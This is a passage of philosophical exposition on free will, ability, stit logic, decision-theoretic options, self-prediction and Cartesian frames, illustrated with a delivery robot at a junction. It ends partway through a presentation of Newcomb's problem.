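The oldest compatibilist reply is the conditional analysis, which takes "he could have done otherwise" to mean "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to". If this is right, the consequence argument must fail, because a man in a deterministic world who turned left might well have turned right if he had chosen to. But Danielle's case has already cast doubt on the analysis. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) report that it was widely accepted until J. L. Austin and Keith Lehrer attacked it in the 1960s.

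The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes a counterexample from Lehrer, who imagines a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he had chosen to take one, he would have taken it. But he can't choose to, and he is "utterly unable to touch one". Danielle's case has the same structure, with wanting in place of choosing. Donald Davidson tried replacing the choice with beliefs and desires that would make the action rational, but Lehrer's character cannot have the desire either. The analysis also fails by ruling out abilities that people have. A good golfer who tries to sink an easy putt and misses was presumably able to sink it, although it is false that she would have done so if she had tried.

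The same problem arises for a program whose code never selects the left turn. "If it selected left, it would go left" is true of that program, but this shows only that the steering works.

### Two senses of breaking a law

David Lewis gave a different reply in 1981. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, explain it with the example of a judge who has just put her hand down on her desk. She was not tied up, paralysed or hypnotised, so it seems she was able to raise it instead. But if determinism is true, raising it after the same past would have required breaking a law of nature, and it sounds absurd to say that she was able to do that.

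Lewis distinguishes two things this could mean. In the weak sense, she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken. In the strong sense, she was able to do something that would itself have broken a law or caused a law-breaking event. Lewis accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one. If she had raised her hand, a tiny "divergence miracle" would have taken place shortly beforehand, perhaps in her brain, but she would not have performed or caused it. An intervention on the robot's turn resembles such a miracle.

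Šuster, in *Arguing about Free Will*, points out that this makes it hard to say which step of the argument Lewis rejects. If N uses the weak sense, the laws are avoidable, so premise 6 is false. If N uses the strong sense, Lewis rejects beta instead. Van Inwagen's repaired operator uses the weak sense, since it depends only on whether a truth might have been false if someone had acted differently. To reject the repaired argument, Lewis therefore has to deny premise 6.

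In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against the charge that free action would require the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that, given his own view of what laws are, he cannot rule out that we have that ability. She thinks a broadly conditional account of abilities would fix this problem.

Lewis also assumed in 1981 that the judge was able to raise her hand. Shortly before his death, he outlined an account of ability to support this assumption. On this account, someone is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that would prevent it and "would not go away if things were just a little different". This seems to classify the robots correctly. If only the exact charge on a steering component keeps a robot from turning right, a slightly different charge would let it turn, so the charge is no obstacle.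 Code that never selects "right" would prevent the turn across more of these small changes. But Lewis thought even a preference could sometimes be an obstacle, and which preferences count seems to depend on why we are asking.

The consequence argument is therefore valid, but one of its premises is disputed. A libertarian finds it obvious that nobody can act in a way that would require different laws of nature, while Lewis finds it just as obvious that the judge could have raised her hand. Further logic will not settle which of them is right.

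### The logic of seeing to it that

The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, is a formal theory of choice that assumes an open future. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff, Ming Xu and John Horty developed it from the 1980s onward. Its models are trees of moments that branch only toward the future, and a history is one complete path through the tree. *Tense and Choice* explains that whether "the parcel will be on time" is true at a moment depends on the history, because the parcel is on time in some histories but not in others.

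An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories that pass through that moment into groups. By choosing, the agent confines the future to one group, but it cannot pick a single history within the group. It also cannot choose between two histories that separate only later.

The deliberative version of the operator, which Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, applied to action, omission, ability and obligation, has two conditions. An agent sees to it that A, at moment m on history h, if and only if

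- A is true at m on every history in the group the agent chooses on h, and
- A is false at m on at least one history through m.

Suppose the delivery robot has 20 minutes to deliver its parcel. At the moment it turns left or right, a bridge keeper decides whether to shut the gate. The theory requires that any choice by one agent can be combined with any choice by the other, so four histories pass through this moment.

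| History | Robot | Keeper | Minutes | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | left | leaves gate open | 10 | yes |
| h2 | left | shuts gate | 30 | no |
| h3 | right | leaves gate open | 16 | yes |
| h4 | right | shuts gate | 16 | yes |

The robot's choices are {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. On h3 it sees to it that the parcel is on time, because the parcel is on time on both h3 and h4 but late on h2. The parcel is also on time on h1, but the robot does not see to it there, because the same choice could have led to h2. The keeper does see to it on h1, because with the gate open, the parcel arrives on time whichever way the robot turns.

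On h2 the parcel is late, but neither the robot nor the keeper sees to that alone. The robot's left turn didn't guarantee it, because the keeper could have opened the gate. Shutting the gate didn't guarantee it either, because the robot could have turned right. Only the two choices together guarantee that the parcel is late. Similarly, someone who wants to know which of several machines is responsible for an accident may find that no single machine saw to it.

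The condition that A is false on some history excludes things that would have happened anyway. *Session 9*, a set of course notes on the logic, explains that if circumstances already made A inevitable, the agent had no choice about it. The robot leaves the junction on all four histories, so it does not see to it that it leaves the junction.

This condition also makes the theory incompatibilist when the tree represents the physical world. If determinism is true, only one history passes through each moment, so nothing is true on one history and false on another, and nobody sees to anything. A compatibilist can still use the logic by building the tree from List's agential histories, which branch even when the physical ones do not.

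But in stit, the agents and their choices are simply given, and beliefs, goals and reasons aren't represented. If we listed a radioactive atom as an agent, with "decay now" and "don't decay now" as its choices, and it then decayed, it would count as having seen to it that it decayed. A libertarian who thinks agency takes more than this has to explain what an agent with an open future does that the atom doesn't.

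### A random walk through memory

The physicist Hans Briegel proposed projective simulation, a method that could be built, as an answer. Brembs (2013), in *Flashback*, describes it as a way to give software agents a degree of freedom without breaking any laws of nature.

The agent's memory is a network of linked clips, which are fragments of remembered experience such as a perception or an action. When the agent perceives something, the matching clip becomes active. Activity then hops at random from clip to clip until it reaches one that stands for an action, and the agent performs that action. The chance of following a link is its weight divided by the total weight of all links leaving the same clip. If the action is rewarded, the links that led to it gain weight.

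Suppose a new robot has a clip for "gate open" with links to "left" and "right", each with a weight of 1. At first it turns left half the time. If it turns left and arrives early, a reward adds 1 to the weight of the "left" link. The weights are then 2 and 1, so it will turn left two times in three. After nine such rewards, the chance of turning left is 10/11, or about 91%.

With a larger network, the walk can pass through memories of similar situations before it reaches an action. The agent then simulates events that resemble its past but never happened, and it may do something new. These simulations follow rules but also depend partly on chance. Briegel writes that such agents "increasingly detach themselves from a strict causal embedding into the surrounding world". Brembs, a neurobiologist who had independently proposed that brains amplify small random fluctuations, welcomed the idea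 as a proof of principle.

Briegel and the philosopher Thomas Müller later argued that such an agent's actions are attributable to it, even though nothing determined them. Unlike the atom, the agent has a memory, and the random steps take place in it. The weights that guide those steps record what the agent did before and how that turned out. A second robot with a different past would probably act differently at the same gate.

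This is a good reason to attribute the turn to the robot and not to the gate. But all of it rests on the memory, and none on the indeterminism. If the engineer replaced a truly random source with a deterministic formula that produced numbers with the same statistics, the robot would have the same weights, the same history of learning and the same claim to its actions. (She may also have picked the rewards, which raises the separate worry that she is manipulating it.)

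### Rewinding the world

*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes a passage in which van Inwagen illustrates the problem of luck. Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and nothing determines which she will do. She tells the truth. Van Inwagen then supposes that God returns the universe a thousand times to exactly its state before her decision and lets it run forward each time.

Suppose Alice lies in about half the replays and tells the truth in the rest. What she will do in the next replay then seems to be a matter of chance. The original run started from the same state, and it can't have been less a matter of chance just because no replays had happened yet. So it seems that she told the truth in the original run by chance.

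The robot with weights of 2 and 1 would turn left in roughly 667 replays out of 1,000. Its memory explains that proportion, but not why the robot turned left in replay 412 and right in replay 413, because its memory was the same at the start of both.

Van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, concludes that free will is a mystery. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo makes the related argument that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish the undetermined actions they regard as free from openly randomised outcomes that nobody would regard as free.

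Kane replies that luck doesn't always take away control. A man swings his arm at a glass table, intending to break it, and random twitches in his muscles leave it undetermined whether he will succeed. If the table breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying it was chance. Kane thinks hard choices involve two such efforts at once. A businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked. She is trying to make herself stop and help, but also to make herself go on, and each effort is an obstacle to the other. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

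This shows that either outcome would be hers. It is less clear that she controls which one occurs, since her efforts are the same at the start of each replay, but she helps in some and leaves in others. A programmer could also imitate Kane's structure by running two planners with conflicting goals and letting noise determine which one controls a robot's wheels. The robot would then do something that one of its planners was working toward, but few libertarians would want to call that free will.

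Agent-causal libertarians, such as Timothy O'Connor and Randolph Clarke, hold that the agent herself causes a free action, so they reply that Alice decides how each replay turns out. Her state beforehand leaves the outcome open, but something does settle it, namely Alice. Van Inwagen answers that the replays would look the same even if Alice caused her actions in this way. Just before the next replay, it would still seem a matter of chance whether she would cause herself to lie or to tell the truth.

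Laskey (2018), in *A Theory of Physically Embodied and Causally Effective Agency*, tries to fit choices of this kind into physics. Quantum theory gives the probability of each outcome when a quantum system undergoes a reduction, an abrupt jump to one of several outcomes. But according to Laskey, the known laws don't constrain when a reduction happens or which set of outcomes it selects from. In Laskey's model, the agent chooses both the timing and the set. These choices can affect behaviour because reductions in quick succession can hold a system in place.

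No law gives a probability for the agent's choice, so nothing requires the replays to settle into a fixed proportion of outcomes. This removes one reason for calling the choice a matter of chance, but it doesn't show that the agent determines the outcome. Laskey says a theory of free choice must attribute the choice to the agent, and then meets this condition by assuming that the agent makes the choice.

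### The dual-laws model

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) of the University of Tokyo propose a formal model in which the agent starts its own actions. They rank agency in four levels: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and what they call agent determinism. They think philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually have the fourth level in mind, and that nobody had formally defined it before.

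The model has two levels. The lower one contains physical quantities x, such as the connection strengths in a neural network. These determine the higher-level functions X that the network computes, so X cannot change unless x does. If this were the only relation between the levels, X would be redundant, because we could replace it with a formula in x and predict everything from the lower level alone.

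So Ohmura and colleagues add a list of symbols, c, that specifies an equation the functions should satisfy. The difference between the two sides of the equation is an error, and the lower level adjusts x to shrink it. The list changes by a law of its own. Leaving out the inputs and some other variables, the two laws are

x(t + 1) = p(x(t), error(c(t), x(t)))

c(T + 1) = P(c(T))

For example, let X double its input and let Y add an adjustable number y to its input. Suppose c first requires X and Y to give the same result in either order. For an input d, applying Y first gives 2d + 2y, and applying X first gives 2d + y. The error is y, so feedback brings y to 0 and everything comes to rest. Now P changes the equation to require that applying Y twice gives the same result as applying X once. For an input of 4, the two sides are 4 + 2y and 8, so feedback moves y from 0 to 2. If y is the position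 of a steering wheel, the robot has begun to turn with no new signal from outside. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law P with the agent's "I" because it changes the equation and so starts the action.

The model doesn't need indeterminism. Neither law contains a chance term, so the complete state at one time fixes every later state. The luck objection therefore doesn't apply to the model, but the consequence argument does, since the starting state and the two laws together entail everything the robot does. Ohmura and colleagues say that their model resembles Clarke's 1993 agent-causal theory. They adopt his idea that causation by agents and causation by events are the same relation between different things, but they leave out the open future that made his theory libertarian.

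They also claim that lower-level laws alone cannot describe the system's behaviour. This claim depends on leaving c out of the lower level. But any real machine must store c somewhere, and a memory chip is as physical as a connection strength. Once we count c among the physical quantities, x and c form a single deterministic system, much as X became part of x. The design is then a slow rule that sets targets for a fast controller, similar to a thermostat with a timer that lowers the temperature at night. Ohmura and colleagues could answer that a thermostat has an absolute target, whereas their targets are relations between functions that the system itself computes. That is a real difference, but it doesn't make the future open.

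### What a random number generator adds

Most programs get their random numbers from a formula that starts from a number called a seed. With the same seed, the robot would turn the same way in every replay, so this kind of randomness doesn't give it the open future a libertarian requires. If the robot instead uses a hardware generator that measures a quantum process, and quantum events really are undetermined, its turn no longer follows from the past and the laws of nature. Step 1 of the consequence argument then doesn't hold for that turn.

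Whether this is useful depends partly on where the engineer puts the generator. Suppose she puts it between the decision and the wheels, so that a coin toss replaces the robot's decision on 10% of trips. Half of those tosses agree with the decision, so the robot takes the wrong road on 5% of trips. In the earlier example, where the bridge saved 2 minutes on average, this adds an average of a tenth of a minute per trip, and the robot has less control over its route than before. If she uses the generator only to break ties, it adds no time on average, but the robot then has no reason for taking one road over the other.

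Chance is most attractive early in deliberation, where it affects which options the robot considers before the robot judges them by its own goals. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, once offered libertarians a model like this as the best version of what they wanted. The future is open until the ideas arrive, and the final choice still follows from reasons. Projective simulation can work in a similar way. But a seeded formula would generate equally good ideas, and Briegel allows that we may not need quantum mechanics to understand how his agents work.

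A hardware generator has one practical advantage, though it concerns security rather than freedom. A thief who had copied the robot's program and seed could predict its route and wait for it, but no copy would reveal the output of a quantum device. An engineer has good reason to pay for that protection.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) have a different reason for thinking that randomness is irrelevant. In *Only what exists can cause*, they argue from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal power that a system has over itself. On their view, conscious beings have genuine free will, but a computer simulating a brain would not genuinely exist or cause anything, even with a better source of random numbers.

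In *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, the roboticists Bello, Licato and Bringsjord set aside the question of whether the future is open. They doubt that answering it would affect whether people ever treat robots as choosing freely. They cite research by Andrew Monroe and colleagues, which suggests that people judge a choice to be free when it is intentional, fits the chooser's desires and is unconstrained. A libertarian can accept that people judge this way and still hold that they are wrong if the future is closed. But she could not then say that the generator makes the robot free, because although it ensures that the past does not settle which way the robot turns, it makes the robot no more able to settle this itself.

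## Which options does an agent choose among?

The expected-utility calculation at the junction compared a left turn with a right turn because the example supplied those two options. Decision theorists usually take the options as given and study how an agent should rank them. But Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that even if we know exactly what an agent believes and wants, we cannot predict what it will do unless we also know which options it is comparing.

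### What an agent can decide to do

Schwarz contrasts a person who falls out of a helicopter with a hiker who reaches a junction. The first person will fall to the ground whatever she believes or wants. Which way the hiker turns depends on her beliefs and desires, and on how they combine into a decision. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. An agent can do something, in Schwarz's sense, if some available decision would bring it about. Without the reference to decisions, the definition would count believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia as something an agent can do. Someone in a different state of mind would believe this, but nobody can come to believe it just by deciding to.

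This sense of "can" is compatibilist, and Schwarz notes that AI researchers already assume that an artificial agent's design and inputs make its actions predictable. It also distinguishes between two robots that will both turn right today, only one of which can turn left. That robot maximises expected utility and turns right because it assigns a 40% probability to a gate being shut. It can turn left because it would have decided to do so if it had assigned 20%. The other robot can't turn left because its code never selects "left", whatever its probabilities and utilities. Danielle's aversion to blond dogs is still a hard case. Schwarz mentions the similar case of a person with severe arachnophobia, and leaves open whether wanting to touch a spider is a possible variation of that person's desires.

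### Savage's functions and Jeffrey's propositions

Knowing what an agent can do does not determine what its options are, because one act has many descriptions. In Schwarz's example, someone finds a shrub and decides to try a berry. It is a blueberry, but for all she knows it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating the berry is also eating a blueberry, but she ought to consider the risk of poison, so the option she evaluates must leave open what kind of berry it is.

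In 1954, Leonard Savage defined an option as a function from states of the world to outcomes. For the delivery robot, turning left assigns a 10-minute trip to the state where the gate is open and a 30-minute trip to the state where it is shut. Turning right assigns a 16-minute trip to both states.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1965 that agents are part of nature, so their acts belong among the states of the world. For him, an option is a proposition that the agent can make true at will, such as "the robot turns left". The expected utility of an option X is then

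EU(X) = Σ P(O given X) × U(O), summed over the possible outcomes O.

(Causal decision theorists replace "O given X" with the supposition that O would happen if the agent chose X.)

Neither answer tells us which functions or propositions belong on the list. Anyone can write down a function that assigns a five-minute trip to every state, but no turn will produce one. Schwarz suggests three conditions for propositions:

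- **Ability:** some available decision would make the proposition true. Otherwise "the robot lifts off into the sky" could be an option, and might have the highest expected utility.
- **Cover:** for anything the agent can bring about, there is an option that would lead to it. A list that contains only "left" is incomplete if the robot can also turn right.
- **Maximality:** no option follows from another. Someone who can raise her left hand or her right hand does not have a third option of raising a hand.

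### When the turn may fail

Suppose there is ice on the left side of the junction. If the robot tries to turn left, it has a 20% chance of sliding into a ditch, in which case the delivery takes 40 minutes. If it gets round the corner, the trip takes 14 minutes on average, as before. The road on the right is clear and still takes 16 minutes.

If "the robot turns left" is one of the options, the ditch drops out of the calculation. Given that the robot turns left, it has not slid into the ditch, so the option scores −14 and beats the road's −16. But trying to turn left really scores

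0.8 × (−14) + 0.2 × (−40) = −19.2,

so the robot should take the road.

Schwarz gives another example of the same mistake. He is almost certain that he has arms, but he gives a little credence to being a brain in a vat. If "I raise my arms" were one of his options, it would score well simply because it rules out his being a brain in a vat. His wish not to be one would then be a reason to raise his arms, which is absurd. Similarly, a robot that assigned higher utility to having working motors than broken ones would have a reason to keep moving.

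An option should not include anything the agent is unsure about. Schwarz considers a strict version of this rule, under which a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision. This version rules out "the robot turns left" as an option, since deciding to turn left doesn't make it certain that the robot will turn.

But options must also be specific enough to distinguish every act the agent could choose from every other. Jeffrey described an expert marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. In effect, he chooses among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. "I shoot at the target" covers far too many of them. A proposition that gave the exact forces would pick out one, but he doesn't know what those forces are and could not become certain of them by deciding. He can't be completely certain even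 of "I shoot at the target", because the rifle might jam. It seems that no ordinary proposition is both specific enough to be his option and one he could become certain of by deciding.

### Decisions as options

One response is to treat options as internal to the agent, where less can interfere with them. Hedden's *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions rather than ordinary physical actions. In his example, which Schwarz quotes in a blog post, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be better than looking for an easier crossing upstream or turning back. But the water is fast and reaches mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden denies that she ought to ford the creek.

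If Jane's options are decisions, she compares deciding to ford the creek with deciding to go upstream and deciding to turn back. The first option now includes the risk that she will fail. "The robot decides to turn left" correctly scores −19.2. The proposal also accounts for cases in which the decision itself matters, such as Schwarz's example of an anxious person who has reason to make up her mind just to stop worrying.

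Schwarz thinks Hedden's idea is on the right track but does not escape the dilemma. "I decide to shoot at the target" is as unspecific as "I shoot at the target", and the marksman doesn't know that he is deciding on one exact combination of forces. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. Outside interference can prevent decisions too. Schwarz imagines a demon who monitors someone's brain and will strike her down as soon as she is about to decide to turn left. Whether she can make that decision depends on a demon she may know nothing about. Hedden accepts that she cannot make the decision in such a case, but replies that decision theory does not apply to it.

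### Schwarz's virtual options

Jeffrey also suggested, for cases like the marksman's, that an agent might choose a gamble instead of a proposition. The robot on the ice would have the option of turning left with probability 0.8 and ending up in the ditch with probability 0.2. It would not need to be certain of anything, but it would need some way to work out that sending a particular signal to its motors results in this gamble. A programmer could write in a formula that lowers the chance of success when there is ice, but then the robot could not learn for itself that worn tyres matter too.

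Schwarz's solution is to invent new propositions to serve as options. Let L be the electrical signal that normally turns the robot left. We add a new element, L*, to the things to which the robot assigns probabilities. L* works like a name tag for L. It does not describe the signal, and nothing about the junction follows from it. When the robot chooses L*, it becomes certain of L*, and a reliable mechanism sends L. Everything it knows about the effects is in conditional probabilities:

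P(turns left given L*) = 0.8

P(slides into the ditch given L*) = 0.2

The robot can learn these by choosing L* and observing what happens. If the chance of sliding is q, L* scores −14 − 26q, so the robot should switch to the left turn once its estimate of q falls below 2/26, or about 8%.

These "virtual" options, as Schwarz calls them, meet both demands. There can be one for each of the marksman's thousands of control states, and he can be certain of the one he chooses because it implies nothing about the outside world. Schwarz's proposal is close to standard practice in AI, where a planning program often has a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and motor command. Schwarz argues that we should understand all rational decision-making in this way, including our own. In everyday cases we can still write "turn left" in decision tables, because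 doing so rarely changes the answer.

Virtual options would also help the robot whose designer included a turn among its options that its wheels cannot make. After a few attempts, the robot would learn that the command for that turn does not produce it, and would choose another route.

But the proposal assumes that choosing L* always sends L. Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, which excludes the demon case. He worries more about an agent that merely suspects there is a demon. Suppose the robot's program may have a bug that crashes it whenever it is about to choose L*. The possible crash is a reason to avoid L*, but the calculation gives it no weight, because given that the robot has chosen L*, the program has not crashed. The ditch example had the same problem, which now arises one step further inside the robot.

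### Can an agent predict its own choice?

The calculation for L* used the probability of each outcome given L*, but not the probability of L* itself. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that there is no such probability while the agent is deliberating. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz sets out two of their arguments and then examines them critically.

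The first argument links probabilities to betting. If someone will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.3, and many theorists take this to be her probability. The method fails when the bet is about what she is about to choose. Suppose the ice has melted, so that the left turn scores −14 and the right turn −16. Someone offers the robot a bet in which it gives up 9 units of utility in exchange for 10 if it turns right. Accepting the bet and turning right gives −16 + 10 − 9 = −15, so the robot does better to decline and turn left. If the stakes are ten times higher, accepting and turning right gives −16 + 100 − 90 = −6, so the robot accepts and turns right. The odds are the same in both cases, but only the larger bet has a net gain that exceeds the 2 units the robot loses by turning right. No single betting rate describes this behaviour,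 so if probabilities are betting rates, the robot has no probability for turning right.

The second argument is that such probabilities would be useless for making the choice. A robot that was 90% sure it would turn left would still have to compare −14 with −16, and the 90% would not change either number.

In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rebuts the main arguments for the thesis and proposes several uses for probabilities about one's own choices. Levi answers Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* and maintains that assigning probabilities to the options in a decision problem "ought to be disallowed".

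The betting argument depends on treating probabilities as betting rates. A boxer could bet against himself and lose on purpose if the bet were large enough, so his bets are a poor guide to how he expects the fight to go, but he may still have an expectation. The second argument is right about comparing options, but agents make forecasts for other purposes too. A robot that is still working out its route may have to tell the recipient when to expect the parcel, and knowing that it has turned left on 80% of past mornings would help.

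For a designer, the two sides' advice is easier to combine than their theories. A transition model assigns no probability to the robot's commands, so the part of the program that compares routes can follow Levi's advice while another part forecasts the arrival time. If the designer assigns probabilities to commands, zeros can cause a problem. The usual definition of P(O given L*) divides by P(L*), so a robot that became certain too early that it would not choose L* could no longer calculate what L* would lead to.

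### The program has not finished computing

McCarthy and Hayes argued that a program may regard several actions as open to it because it has not yet computed which one it will take. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) uses a similar idea to explain how a deterministic robot in a deterministic world could rightly believe it has free will.

Their robot has a conscious Turing machine for a brain, a model in which many processors compete at every tick of a clock to put a small piece of information into a tiny shared memory. The memory then broadcasts the winning piece to all of them. When the robot has to find a chess move, one processor might broadcast the question "Which move should I make?", and others respond with suggestions and possible consequences until the robot settles on a move. In a deterministic world, the move is already fixed, but the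 robot can find out what it is only by computing it, which takes time. Meanwhile, the robot knows it has several moves to choose from and that it will make whichever one it decides is best.

Blum and Blum distinguish free will from its exercise and from the feeling of having it. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has. The exercise of free will is choosing the option one believes has the greatest utility, and the feeling of free will is the conscious thinking that leads to the choice. Their definition of free will is stricter than most libertarians would want, while their definition of its exercise is close to McCarthy's simple deterministic free will. They argue that the feeling comes from recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take more computation, and they reject the physicist Seth Lloyd's suggestion that we seem to have free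 will because we cannot predict our decisions.

An outsider could still predict the robot's choice by running a copy of its program. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell considers the stronger claim that we cannot always predict what a free agent will do, even if we have full information about it and it uses no randomness.

A simple robot can defeat some predictions. Suppose it has a screen that displays a forecast of its next turn, and it is programmed to do the opposite of whatever the screen shows. No forecast on the screen can be correct. But an engineer who hides her forecast from the robot can be right every time, so the robot defeats only predictions it can respond to.

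### Cartesian frames

In the theory of Cartesian frames, an agent is something that can choose freely from a set of acts, and the theory describes mathematically what those acts let it do. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, developed the theory in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) introduces it to philosophers.

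A Cartesian frame has a set A of acts, a set E of environments, and a rule that gives a world a · e for each act a and environment e. We can write it as a matrix with a row for each act and a column for each environment. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway. The numbers show how much she likes each result:

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
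|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The seaside road makes her late when it rains and has a good view only when it is sunny. The highway always gets her there on time.

Garrabrant (2020), in the slides for a talk called *Cartesian Frames*, defines three powers an agent can have over a set S of worlds:

- It can **ensure** S if some act a gives a · e in S for every environment e.
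- It can **prevent** S if some act a gives a · e outside S for every environment e.
- It **controls** S if it can both ensure and prevent S.

The driver can ensure a 5 by taking the highway. She cannot prevent a 5, because the seaside road also gives one when it is cloudy, so she does not control whether she gets a 5. She controls nothing else in this frame either. To control a set of worlds S, an agent needs one act whose possible worlds all lie in S and another whose possible worlds all lie outside it. Both of the driver's acts can lead to the same world, a 5, so no set S meets this condition.

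Now she discovers a road through the countryside that is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and is unaffected by the weather. This adds a row:

| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She can still ensure a 5 by taking the highway, and she can now prevent one by taking the countryside road, so she controls whether she gets a 5.

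Control is a stronger notion than seeing to it that something happens, as stit logic defines it. In stit logic, even the driver with two roads sees to it that she gets a 5 by taking the highway, because the seaside road might have led to something else. To control whether she gets a 5, she also needs an act that rules out a 5 whatever the weather.

Control also depends on how finely we describe the worlds. In the first matrix, a cloudy drive by the sea and a drive on the highway count as the same world because she likes them equally. If the descriptions also included which road she took, the two rows would have no world in common, and she would control which road she took from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues define ways to move between coarse and fine descriptions, so we can check which powers an agent gains or loses.

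### Control and observation

In this theory, observing something means being able to make one's acts depend on it. An agent can observe a set of possible worlds S if, for any two of its acts a0 and a1, it also has an act that gives the same result as a0 whenever the resulting world is in S and the same result as a1 whenever it is not.

In the earlier example, a road crew closes one of the two roads at a junction each morning. The robot at the junction can choose among all four acts below if it can read the crew's sign, but only the first two if it cannot.

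| | Left road closed | Right road closed |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | not delivered | delivered |
| Go right | delivered | not delivered |
| Take the open road | delivered | delivered |
| Take the closed road | not delivered | not delivered |

Each world specifies which road is closed and whether the robot delivers the parcel. With four acts, the robot can observe which road is closed. For instance, "take the open road" has the same result as "go right" when the left road is closed and "go left" when it isn't. The robot can also control whether it delivers the parcel. With two acts, it can't observe which road is closed or control whether it delivers the parcel.

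Garrabrant proves that, as long as there is at least one environment, no agent can both control and observe the same thing. If an agent could do both with S, it would have an act a1 that ensures S and an act a0 that prevents S. Because it can observe S, it would also have an act a that copies a0 in worlds in S and a1 in worlds outside S. In any environment, if a leads to a world in S, it has the same result as a0, which is never in S. If a leads to a world outside S, it has the same result as a1, which is always in S. Both cases are contradictory, so a cannot exist. For the robot, a would be the plan "deliver the parcel if and only if I don't deliver it".

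Garrabrant also proves that anything an agent can both ensure and observe is true in every world in the matrix. The robot can ensure and observe that one of the roads is closed only because one of them is always closed.

The first theorem resembles Levi's view of deliberation, because what the robot is choosing cannot also be an input to the choice. But the theorem rules out only having an act for every possible way of responding to S, so it doesn't show that the robot can't assign a probability to its choice. It also explains why the screen's forecasts fail. If the screen were always right, the robot would control what it showed by choosing which way to turn, and so could not observe it. So if the robot can read the screen and do the opposite, the screen is not always right.

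These definitions are all-or-nothing, which can give odd results. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent knows whether it is raining and chooses whether to carry an umbrella. He then adds an environment in which a meteor strikes and the agent is never born. Every act can now lead to the same world, so the agent controls nothing, not even whether it carries an umbrella, however unlikely the meteor is. The agent also counts as observing whether the meteor strikes, because all its acts have the same result in that environment and any plan conditional on the strike succeeds trivially. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities to the theory as future work.

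### Smaller agents and larger ones

Cartesian frames can also represent one agent as part of another. If the driver with three roads promises not to use the countryside road, she becomes the driver with two roads, whom Garrabrant and colleagues call an additive subagent. She then loses control over whether she gets a 5. In general, removing acts never gives an agent control over anything new.

A multiplicative subagent is more like a member of a team. In the earlier example, the bridge keeper decides, at the moment the robot turns, whether to shut the gate. The parcel is late only if the robot turns left and the keeper shuts the gate. In the robot's frame, the keeper is part of the environment. The robot can ensure that the parcel is on time by turning right, but it cannot ensure that the parcel is late, so it does not control which happens. If we move the keeper's choice from the environment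 into the agent, we get a team with four joint acts. One of them makes the parcel late and the others get it there on time, so the team controls whether the parcel is late, which neither member controls alone.

The mathematics does not determine which side of the matrix is the agent. Swapping the rows and columns of the driver's frame gives another Cartesian frame, in which the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment. The theory also does not specify which acts belong in the matrix. If an engineer included only the turn that a deterministic robot will actually make, the matrix would have a single row, and by these definitions the robot would control nothing and observe everything.

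## What does an agent control by choosing?

A list of options does not specify what depends on the choice among them. To compare two roads, the delivery robot has to work out what the world would be like if it took each one. It lets some things vary with its choice and holds others fixed, treating the things that vary as if its choice could make a difference to them. Decision theorists disagree about which things should vary.

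Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show that three rival theories share one formula for the expected utility of an option a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o in the scenario where the agent does a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

The theories differ in how the agent builds the scenario.

- **Evidential decision theory** uses P(o | a), the ordinary probability of o given a. The agent supposes that it has learned that it does a, and revises its other beliefs to match.
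- **Causal decision theory** uses P(o | do(A = a)). The agent intervenes on its act A, so only the act and its effects change.
- **Functional decision theory** uses P(o | do(F = a)), where F is the output of the computation the agent runs to reach its decision. Everything that depends on that output changes, including the behaviour of any other machine that runs the same computation.

The three formulas give the same answer if the robot's turn correlates only with its own effects, such as the delivery time. They can give different answers if the turn also correlates with something else, such as someone's prediction of it.

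### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969. An agent sees an opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
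|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
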